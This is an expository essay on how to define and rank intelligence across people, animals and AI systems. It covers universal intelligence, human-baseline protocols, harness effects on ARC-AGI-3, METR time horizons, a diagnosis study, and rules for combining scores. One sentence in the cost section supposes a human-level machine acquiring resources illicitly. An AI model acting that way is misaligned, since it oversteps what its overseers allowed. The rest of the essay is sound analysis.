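There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on it. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

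A toy calculation with two environments, a switching game and chess, shows how the weights work. In the switching game, the agent earns a reward whenever it does the opposite of its previous action, and the rewards shrink as the game goes on. Suppose the shortest description of the switching game is 3 bits long and that of chess is 10 bits. (The real figures would be much larger, especially for chess.) A chess program earns the full reward at chess and nothing at switching. A simple learner that only records which recent actions earned rewards gets half the reward at switching, because it needs a few moves to learn the pattern, and nothing at chess.

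| Agent | Reward at switching (weight 1/8) | Reward at chess (weight 1/1,024) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 0 | 1 | about 0.001 |
| Simple learner | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The simple learner scores 64 times as high as the chess program. Legg and Hutter likewise rank a basic learning program above Deep Blue, which could not exploit even trivial patterns outside chess. They add that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

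Their formula applies to any agent, from one that acts at random to AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest possible score, and nobody chose the environments to suit humans. Its main drawback is that K is not computable, so a tester could only estimate an agent's score from a sample of environments. The ranking of agents can also change with the choice of reference computer.

The weights are also a problem. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters, too few to describe a hospital, so everything a doctor can do there adds almost nothing to her score.

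Humans might not come first on a measure of universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter suspect that people would not score very highly compared with some machine-learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in processing input from human senses. Lists of human faculties and jobs favour people over animals from the start, and Chollet deliberately limits his scope to tasks that matter to people. Universal intelligence gives people no such advantage, and nobody knows where they would rank. Legg later helped Burnell draw up the list of human faculties, which researchers can at least turn into tests.

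### Whether humans are general at all

In December 2025, two prominent AI researchers argued in public about whether humans have general intelligence, an exchange described in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". In his view, people use the term for human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general. For example, he said people play chess badly compared with machines because they can't keep enough possible sequences of moves in memory.

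LeCun had given a more mathematical argument in an earlier interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. Roughly one million nerve fibres carry signals from the eye to the brain. If each fibre is either on or off, there are 2^(2^n) ways to sort all possible signals into two classes, where *n* is the number of fibres. Three fibres allow 256 ways, and a million allow a number with too many digits for anyone to write out. A brain could learn only a tiny fraction of these ways of sorting.

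Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he regards brains as approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory, and he argued that such a system can learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also thought it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747.

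Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues answered Hassabis in February 2026. Following Legg and Hutter, they define universal intelligence as acting intelligently in all computable environments. They take general intelligence in Hassabis's sense to mean adapting to any computable task given enough time and resources. They say humans can do neither, because real brains have limited memory, time and attention. Even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.

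Hassabis is right that a system can be general without being able to learn everything. Nearly all the ways of sorting signals in LeCun's calculation are patternless and useless. Any computer of realistic size could also represent only a tiny share of them, so the argument counts against every AI as much as against people. Chollet's comparison with physical fitness is more helpful. Human bodies evolved for running on the savanna, yet people also swim across lakes, climb Everest and play basketball. They would still die almost anywhere else in the universe. Chollet thinks human minds are general in the same limited sense as human bodies.

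LeCun is right that people easily overlook the limits of their own abilities. In experiments Chollet cites, people quickly find a nearly shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked to find the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest possible programs.

Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines doesn't help much with a ranking either. An ordinary laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, so that property can't rank people above laptops. His other examples are inventions that many people developed over a long time, so they are weaker evidence about any one brain.

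Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for *superhuman adaptable intelligence* instead of AGI. They define it as AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new tasks. This definition counts abilities outside the human range and doesn't rely on the idea that humans can do everything.

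A judge still has to choose the new tasks on which to measure speed, and decide whether to count hours, examples or dollars. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful. They mention economic value as one possibility, but that would bring back the difficulties with the job market. They also expect specialised systems to do best, and write that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. A judge would then have to decide whether a collection of specialised systems counts as one being. In any case, an AI that met their definition would rank above people.

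### One language model under four definitions

Consider a large language model that reads and writes text and remembers nothing once a conversation ends.

This model's abilities are uneven across the list of faculties. It knows more facts than any person and writes fluently, but it can't hear or move. It also learns only during training or within a single conversation, which Burnell and colleagues say is true of many current systems. If "human-level" means reaching the human median in all ten faculties, this model falls short, no matter how much law and chemistry it knows.

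The same model may do much better if we judge it by paid work. Office workers spend much of their time reading, writing and programming, and George Hotz already ranks a model above himself at some programming jobs. An employer can also work around the model's poor memory by giving it files of notes. Its rank then depends mostly on how much physical work the chosen jobs involve.

On Chollet's measure, a model's standing varies from task to task. If an exam resembles texts in its training data, the model's priors are large and a top mark earns little credit. On a truly new puzzle, the enormous amount it has read barely reduces its credit, because only knowledge relevant to the task counts as priors. LeCun is harsher. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he suggests that current models aren't intelligent, because real intelligence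 appears when one solves new problems without prior training. Finding out whether a given model can do that requires testing it on new problems, since the size of its training data doesn't settle the question.

Universal intelligence gives law and chemistry very little weight, because any environment with courts or laboratories in it takes a very long program to describe. It gives most of its weight to tiny environments like the switching game. The model, a person and the simple learner would probably all find the pattern in that game within a few moves, so the three might score almost the same on games that easy.

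Ranking this model against animals as well as people requires a definition that covers them all. A definition based on paid work leaves animals out. Chollet's conditions would limit the comparison to tasks that a person, a chimpanzee and the model can all learn, which would exclude most of what people do better than chimpanzees. Legg and Hutter's formula covers every candidate, but nobody can compute the scores. The list of faculties is the most practical starting point, provided whoever does the ranking adds abilities that people lack, such as a dog's sense of smell, and decides how much each ability counts.

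## Testing people and machines on equal terms

The conditions of a test can matter as much as its questions. Changing the software around one recent AI model raised its best score on a benchmark from 62.7% to 99.9%. In another study, physicians correctly diagnosed 22% of difficult cases from memory and 36% with textbooks and a search engine.

### A protocol in three stages

Burnell and colleagues propose testing the AI and people on the same tasks, then mapping the AI's strengths and weaknesses against the people's results.

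The paper lists ten faculties and proposes testing the AI on several tasks for each. Each task should isolate one faculty, because a low mark on a task that needs both memory and planning doesn't show which of the two the system lacks. Testers should also keep the tasks private, or *held out*. A system trained on the questions could repeat the answers, and its score would be poor evidence of how it handles new ones. An independent third party should audit the tasks and results so that outsiders can trust them.

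The tasks should range from things most people find easy to things few people can do. A tester who set only difficult exam questions would miss the tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. The format should vary too, because it can raise or lower a score for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. A system might do well at multiple choice by eliminating bad options, then fail when it has to write the answer itself.

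Next, a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education should do the same tasks. Computer science students are easy to recruit, but they would set the human level too high on some tasks and perhaps too low on others. People and AI should get the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. If only one side sees an example of a correct answer, part of the difference in scores comes from the example.

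Finally, the tester gives each person and each system an overall score for every faculty and works out the system's percentile on each. The simplest overall score is the average of the task scores. Burnell and colleagues suggest that item-response theory could be more robust. This statistical method estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together.

Each percentile needs a margin of error. The tasks may be badly worded, too similar, or measure something other than the intended faculty. AI systems also behave partly at random, so the same system can get very different results when it repeats a task. The percentile also depends on which people were sampled. Suppose an AI beats 120 of 200 people, which puts it at the 60th percentile. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range from about the 53rd to the 67th. If the AI scores 70 on one run and 74 on the next,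 and 20 of the 200 people scored between those marks, its percentile rises by ten points.

### Conditions that change the result

Tools are the biggest obstacle to testing people and machines on equal terms. Burnell and colleagues would test an AI system as a whole, with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and users get the whole system. They concede that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, the software that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. This is like saying that people become more intelligent when they pick up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If an AI can search the internet during a history test, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory.

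They propose at least giving people the same tools as the machine. But this doesn't always make conditions equal, since a code interpreter doesn't help someone who can't program.

If only the human has a time limit, a person who would have finished the next morning gets no credit, while the AI can keep trying. Burnell and colleagues propose measuring speed as well as accuracy, because a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

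Practice and pay also affect the comparison. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that before its main tests, it chooses a suitable harness for each model and fixes spurious failures on a small separate set of tasks. People rarely get a comparable warm-up. They also get bored, and a participant who earns a flat fee has less reason to persist with a hard problem than one who earns a bonus for solving it.

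The same system can look excellent or useless depending on how many attempts it gets and whether it must succeed once or every time. An AI that solves a certain problem 30% of the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰), but almost no chance of solving it all ten times. Real attempts are less independent. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always solved about a third of the tasks, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Extra attempts would mostly help with the tasks it sometimes solves.

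Counting the best of ten attempts is reasonable only if someone can recognise the correct one. A programmer can often do this by running each program, but a patient given ten different diagnoses can't tell which to believe.

### Human level at any cost and at human cost

*At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (Grace, 2015) points out that people use "human-level" both for a machine that matches human thinking at any price and for one that does so for what a human would cost. The first kind could arrive years earlier and would matter much less to the economy, but people often imagine both arriving together.

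AI Impacts thinks each meaning suits different questions. A machine that matches people at any price is enough to raise questions about how the public will respond or whether the machine will acquire resources illicitly. For questions about jobs and economic growth, the machine has to be as cheap as a person.

AI Impacts found it hard to estimate the delay between the two, but it is easy to calculate if we assume a rate at which prices fall. If the cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, a system that costs *r* times as much as a person will reach human cost after log *r* ÷ log 13 years.

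| Cost compared with a person | Time to reach human cost |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 11 months |
| 100 times | 1.8 years |
| 100,000 times | 4.5 years |

The last row applies to a system that costs $10 billion a year to do the work of someone paid $100,000. At this rate, even a human-level AI that expensive would become affordable within a little over four years.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. If prices fell only threefold a year, the system in the last row would take more than ten years to reach human cost. A rate measured on benchmark questions also may not apply to jobs, which involve supervision, mistakes and waiting for other people.

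### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness

ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's grid puzzles, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out what each action does, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The benchmark is meant to measure how efficiently a player learns, so the number of actions matters as well as whether the player finishes.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, explains the human baseline in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It tested about 500 members of the general public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed, and they attempted about nine games per session. The baseline for each level of a game is the median number of actions among the players who completed it.

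The sample is large and the participants had a reason to try hard, but the median leaves out everyone who failed. Suppose ten people try a level and only four finish it, in 40, 50, 60 and 90 actions. The baseline is 55 actions, the median of those four counts. An AI that needs 55 actions has matched the typical successful player and done better than the typical participant, who never finished. ARC Prize also reports that humans can solve every game, but this doesn't mean that any one person solved them all.

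ARC Prize tested Astra in two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue. These are some of the scores, with the total cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
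|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* contrasts 62.7% with 99.9%. Each figure is the best result in its harness, so the two come from different levels of effort. At the same level, the gap between harnesses ranges from about 36 to 80 points.

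A poor harness can make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes the company's puzzlement when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% despite having solved open problems in mathematics. Turning on retained reasoning and compaction tripled the model's scores on the public games and cut the text it produced to a sixth.

The provider adapter seems the fairer choice for a comparison with people. The human players remembered what they had been thinking a moment before, whereas a model in the standard harness loses its earlier thinking and has only its notes. ARC Prize uses the standard harness because it wants to compare models from different companies through the same simple interface, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to succeed that way.

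ARC Prize tried a third harness in which Astra could run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes and another to predict the guards' patrols. The human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the results from this harness as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

With the provider adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize concluded that Astra had surpassed human parity in action efficiency, but did not conclude that it was AGI.

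The 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human participants roughly $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts, far more than the number of games in the benchmark. ARC Prize also put the cost of the energy a participant's brain uses at 0.067 cents per game, about 1/19,000 of the payment. An employer should use the higher figure, since hiring people means paying for their time.

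### METR's time horizons

METR compares AI with skilled professionals and expresses the result in hours. A model's *50% time horizon* is how long a human expert takes on tasks at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the time horizon is not how long the AI spends working.

METR hires people to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper behind the method, METR also paid them extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours, while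 the AIs had no time limit.

METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded at it. It then runs each AI six times on every task and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as task length rises. The AI's 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the reliability required. METR's February 2026 estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes, or nearly two working days, at 50% reliability and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. Extending the curve to 99% would give about nine seconds, but that number should not be taken literally. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, including very short ones, to measure them accurately.

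Even the 50% figures are uncertain. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) then put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved most of the available tasks, leaving few long ones to test its limits. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

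In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This length is presumably the 50% horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR had added much longer tasks, but most of the human times for them are estimates rather than measurements, so the human baseline for these tasks is partly a guess.

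Faisal cites the investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data published by Google DeepMind and OpenAI to estimate horizons at 80% reliability. On real work, Naam found horizons of about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons he extrapolated from METR's chart were about 5 and 11 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Such a large difference is a reason not to assume that a horizon on well-specified software tasks also applies to office work.

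METR gives some reasons for the difference. Its tasks have clear instructions and results a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and vaguer standards of success. The human testers also know nothing about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time. For both reasons, the headline number makes AI look closer to an experienced employee than it is.

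Other choices count against the AI. METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates how long a task takes, so a task that most people failed can look as short as one that everybody solved. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failures into account raises the horizons by 28–47%. If METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 12-hour horizon could then be between about 5 and 28 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more robust than the estimate of any one model's horizon.

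The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for the AIs. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

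### Microsoft's diagnosis study

In October 2026, Microsoft announced results for MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system, in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. In the test, a physician or an AI works through a simulated case by asking questions and ordering examinations, then gives a diagnosis. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time. Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and web search. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

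Microsoft reported a similar test in 2025, in which an earlier version scored 85% and 21 American and British doctors scored 19.9%. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that the doctors had to work without search engines, textbooks, colleagues, specialists or AI. Few doctors would work on a baffling case that way. In the 2026 study, access to references reduced the system's advantage from nearly four times the physicians' accuracy to 2.3 times. A gap of 47 percentage points remained, so a lack of references cannot explain the system's whole lead.

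A more serious problem is that the physicians were generalists. Park cites TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams handle such difficult cases in real hospitals. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) explains that MAI-DxO simulates a panel of clinical experts. The study therefore compared a simulated panel with individual doctors, and a real panel of specialists would be a better match on the hard cases. The gap was smaller, at 33 points, on the emergency cases, which are closer to generalists' normal work.

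The budget for examinations matters too, because a doctor who can order every scan will miss less. In the 2025 test, physicians spent an average of $2,963 per case. OpenAI's o3 model, working without Microsoft's system, diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly but spent $7,850 per case.

The hard cases also came from a published journal, so a model could have read some of the answers during training. Results on cases published after training ended would be the best evidence against that. A written simulation leaves out anything a doctor might notice by looking at the patient. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, which should better show whether the system helps them.

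### Signs of an unfair comparison

Many human baselines are reported in far less detail than these three. In a 2025 position paper, Wei, Paskov and colleagues used a checklist based on measurement theory to review 115 human baselines from evaluations of large AI models. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and AI. Without an adequate description of a baseline, readers can't tell whether the people or the AI did better, even if the testers did nothing wrong.

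Some signs suggest that a comparison favours the AI:

- The report gives a "human" or "expert" score without saying how many people took the test or how the testers found them.
- The questions were on the internet before the model's training ended.
- The AI's score is the best of several runs or settings, while each person had one attempt.
- The people had to work without things they use every day, such as reference books or colleagues.
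- The report gives the AI's accuracy but not its price.

Others suggest that it favours people:

- The testers used a model's default settings, or a harness that discards its reasoning, and never checked whether another set-up would do better.
- The human score comes only from people who finished, or combines the best answers of a whole team.
- People saw a picture where the model received a long list of numbers.
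- The testers marked correct answers wrong because the model used an unexpected format.
- The article is new but the model is a year old.

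## Turning many scores into one ranking

A fair test of several abilities produces a list of scores for each person, animal or machine. To say which comes first or second overall, a judge has to turn those lists into one ranking. In one special case, the judge can do this without deciding how much each ability matters.

### Dominance

One being *dominates* another if it is at least as good at every ability on the list and better at one or more. A being can't rank below one it dominates, whatever weights a judge gives the abilities. A judge who finds dominance can therefore rank the two without choosing weights.

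Dominance becomes rare as the list of abilities grows. Suppose the abilities are unrelated to one another, and two beings are equally likely to be better at each. The chance that the same being is better at all *k* abilities is 2 × (½)^*k*, which is 1 in 16 for five abilities and 1 in 512 for ten. If abilities tend to go together, as they do among people, the chance is higher, but in many pairs neither being will dominate the other.

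If one being dominates another on a list of abilities, adding an ability to the list can end that dominance. An AI might dominate bats on a list of office skills, for example, but not once the list includes sonar. If each being is already better than the other at something, adding abilities can't make either one dominant. To rank second by dominance alone, an AI would have to dominate every other being except one, and that one would have to dominate the AI.

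### Four rules for the same five scores

A complete ranking therefore needs a rule for combining scores. Suppose an AI takes tests of five abilities, and its percentiles among adults are 99, 99, 90, 10 and 30. The median adult scores 50 on each. Neither scores higher on every test, and four reasonable rules don't all put the same one ahead.

| Rule | AI | Median adult | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
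| Plain average | 65.6 | 50 | the AI |
| Geometric mean (multiply the five scores and take the fifth root) | 48.4 | 50 | the adult, narrowly |
| Minimum (the worst score) | 10 | 50 | the adult, by far |
| Average with the last two abilities counted three times | 45.3 | 50 | the adult |

The first three rules differ in how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. In a plain average, a point gained on one score offsets a point lost on another, while under the minimum rule only the lowest score counts. The right rule depends on what the AI is for. A firm that can choose to give the AI only the work it does well loses little from its weaknesses, so even the plain average may underrate the AI. Someone who wants it to run a remote weather station alone should care more about its worst score, because nobody will be there to do the tasks it can't.

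The fourth rule differs from the first only in its weights. The AI averages 96 on the first three abilities and 20 on the last two, so it leads until the last two carry about 60% of the total weight. That threshold is more useful than either average because readers can decide for themselves whether the last two abilities matter that much.

Even a plain average assumes that the distances between scores are meaningful. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a small step in a benchmark score can be a large gain in capability, or a large step a small gain. The choice of scale can therefore change the order of a ranking as well as the size of the gaps. A geometric mean, for example, averages the logarithms of the scores and converts the result back. Two judges who both average the scores could reach opposite verdicts on this AI just because one of them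 uses a logarithmic scale.

The median adult in this example is also an unusual person, since hardly anyone is exactly average at everything. If the five abilities were unrelated among people, half of all adults would have a worst score below 13, so the AI's worst score of 10 would be quite ordinary. If the abilities were perfectly correlated, everyone would have five equal scores. The share of adults whom the AI outperforms is very different in the two cases:

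| Rule | If abilities are perfectly correlated | If abilities are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 66% | 88% |
| Geometric mean | 48% | 70% |
| Minimum | 10% | 41% |
| Last two counted three times | 45% | 38% |

Real people are somewhere between these extremes, so an average percentile of 65.6 is not the same as ranking at the 65.6th percentile overall. To find an AI's place among people, a judge has to apply the chosen rule to many individuals' full sets of scores. Of the world's six billion adults, anywhere from about 700 million to 5.4 billion could rank above this AI.

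### The ten-domain AGI score

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to give AI systems a single score for general intelligence. It uses ten domains from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means that a system matches a highly proficient, well-educated adult in all ten.

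| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 on this list, so it ranks higher under any weights, but the size of its lead depends on the weights. If memory storage counted for half the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 32 and GPT-4 about 15.

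GPT-5 scores zero on storing new information, such as remembering today what a user said yesterday. This lowers its total by 10 points, as a few minor gaps in other domains would, so a reader who sees only "57%" can't tell that one ability is missing altogether. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. They also call their equal weights one of many possible choices, made to favour breadth. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which fits badly with simply adding up the scores.

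They also warn that strengths can hide weaknesses. Developers make up for the missing memory by giving a model very long texts to read each time, which is expensive and, they argue, won't work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. If that is right, good results on short tasks are weak evidence that the system could manage long ones.

The score has an upper limit too. GPT-5 gets 10 points for mathematics, and so would a system far better than any mathematician. An AI can at most tie with the ideal adult, so the score can't show that an AI ranks above people. The 57% isn't a percentile either, because few real adults would get full marks in every domain.

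In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), Fares Fourati criticised the plain average, arguing that human abilities depend on one another, so excellence in one domain shouldn't make up for a total lack of another. He used a family of averages with an adjustable exponent. An exponent of 1 gives the plain average, 0 gives the geometric mean, and −1 gives the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores the most of the three. His measure is the average result over all exponents from −1 to 1.

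| Model | Plain average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

(His plain average for GPT-5 is one point higher than the published total.)

These results depend heavily on the rule, but Fourati's alternative is also arbitrary. A true geometric mean is zero whenever one of the scores is zero. GPT-5 gets 16 only because Fourati replaced its zero with a millionth of full marks. If he had used a hundredth, it would have got about 39, and with a billionth it would have got about 8. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30% of full marks, its plain average would rise by three points, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55.

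In support of his measure, Fourati notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, because the designers could have raised or lowered those scores by choosing easier or harder puzzles.

The project's website, also titled *A Definition of AGI*, gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so its numbers don't describe the leading models of late 2026. A combined score can hide a zero in newer models too. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were tied at 73 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's intelligence index, according to *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*. But on a test of physics reasoning, GPT-5.2 had scored 0% and Gemini 9%.

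### The case against any single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such disagreements can't be settled. They imagine someone who sorts all cognitive tasks into types, gives each type a weight, measures a system on all of them and combines the results with a formula that penalizes serious incompetence. This "Model X" gives the system an intelligence level of 3.56. But there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different answer. They see no fact that could decide between the two, because goals and environments can be classified and weighted in countless ways.

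Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence still has this problem, even though a formula sets the weights, because the weights depend on the choice of reference computer. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this choice can decide the whole ranking. For any computable way of acting, however foolish it seems, some reference computer gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes. On that computer, a very short program describes an environment that rewards exactly this way of acting, so that environment gets nearly all the weight.

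In the earlier toy example, for instance, a computer with the rules of chess built in might need 3 bits to describe chess and 10 to describe the switching game, the reverse of the original figures. The chess program would then score 256 times as high as the simple learner, instead of one sixty-fourth as high. Leike and Hutter also proved that across all computable environments, no way of acting dominates any other, so even comparing by dominance gives no ranking if the list is long enough.

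Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that no scale is neutral, but not every ranking is arbitrary. GPT-5 ranks above GPT-4 on the ten domains under Model X, Model Y and any other model in which a higher score in any domain raises the overall score. Many comparisons in which neither system dominates will also give the same result under all the weights that anyone would defend. They might answer that the list of domains is arbitrary too. That is a good reason to name the list, but an employer or a regulator usually has a particular one in mind.

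Their argument also depends partly on how strongly different abilities correlate. They write that a linear scale loses a huge amount of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". In people, and apparently in AI models, the correlations are fairly strong.

### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single quantity, *g* or general intelligence, explains this. Researchers today usually measure such a quantity by finding the *first principal component*, the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. If five tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, the first component captures (1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 60% of the variation, compared with 20% if the tests are unrelated.

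In people the figure is typically 40–60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which also summarises the evidence that *g* predicts job performance, education and health. The *g* scores from independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95.

That last result is a serious answer to Chilson and Schwitzgebel. Among people, Model X and Model Y could use different tests and still produce nearly the same ranking. The general factor is therefore a reasonable basis for ranking people overall, but it leaves out about half the variation, so someone with a high *g* can still be poor at drawing maps.

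Krakauer separates the statistical pattern, in which scores on different tests rise together, from its cause. The cause could be a single capacity, such as the speed of the brain. Each test could instead draw on many small abilities, with any two tests sharing some of them. Or abilities could help one another grow, as reading builds vocabulary and vocabulary makes reading easier. Only the first explanation involves a single thing that a person has more or less of.

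### The general factor in AI models

Several studies have looked for the same pattern in AI, treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Krakauer found that one component accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. He cites an earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, which put the figure at about 66%. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% and finds up to three factors stronger than chance would produce.

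Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives a lower figure, about half, for a more varied set of recent benchmarks. The research group also found a much smaller second component, of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at multi-step computer tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness".

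The benchmarks also rank models in fairly similar orders. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 of them, where 1 would mean identical order. The median was 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, only a little below the 0.79 for those in the same category.

This agreement is the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. An index value has no meaning by itself, but Epoch AI fits a curve for each benchmark that converts the value into an expected score. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 had an index of 126 in March 2023, Gemini 3 Pro reached 153 in November 2025 and Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026. The uncertainty range is 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5 and 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro are both clearly ahead of GPT-4, but because their ranges overlap, we can't tell from the index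 which of the two is better.

Part of the general factor in models arises because models improve over time. Among children aged 3 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both grow with age. Krakauer warns of a similar effect when models from different years are compared. Early models are bad at everything and later ones are good at everything, which would produce a general factor even if the abilities had nothing else in common. Models also share much of their training data, and companies train them with the well-known benchmarks in mind.

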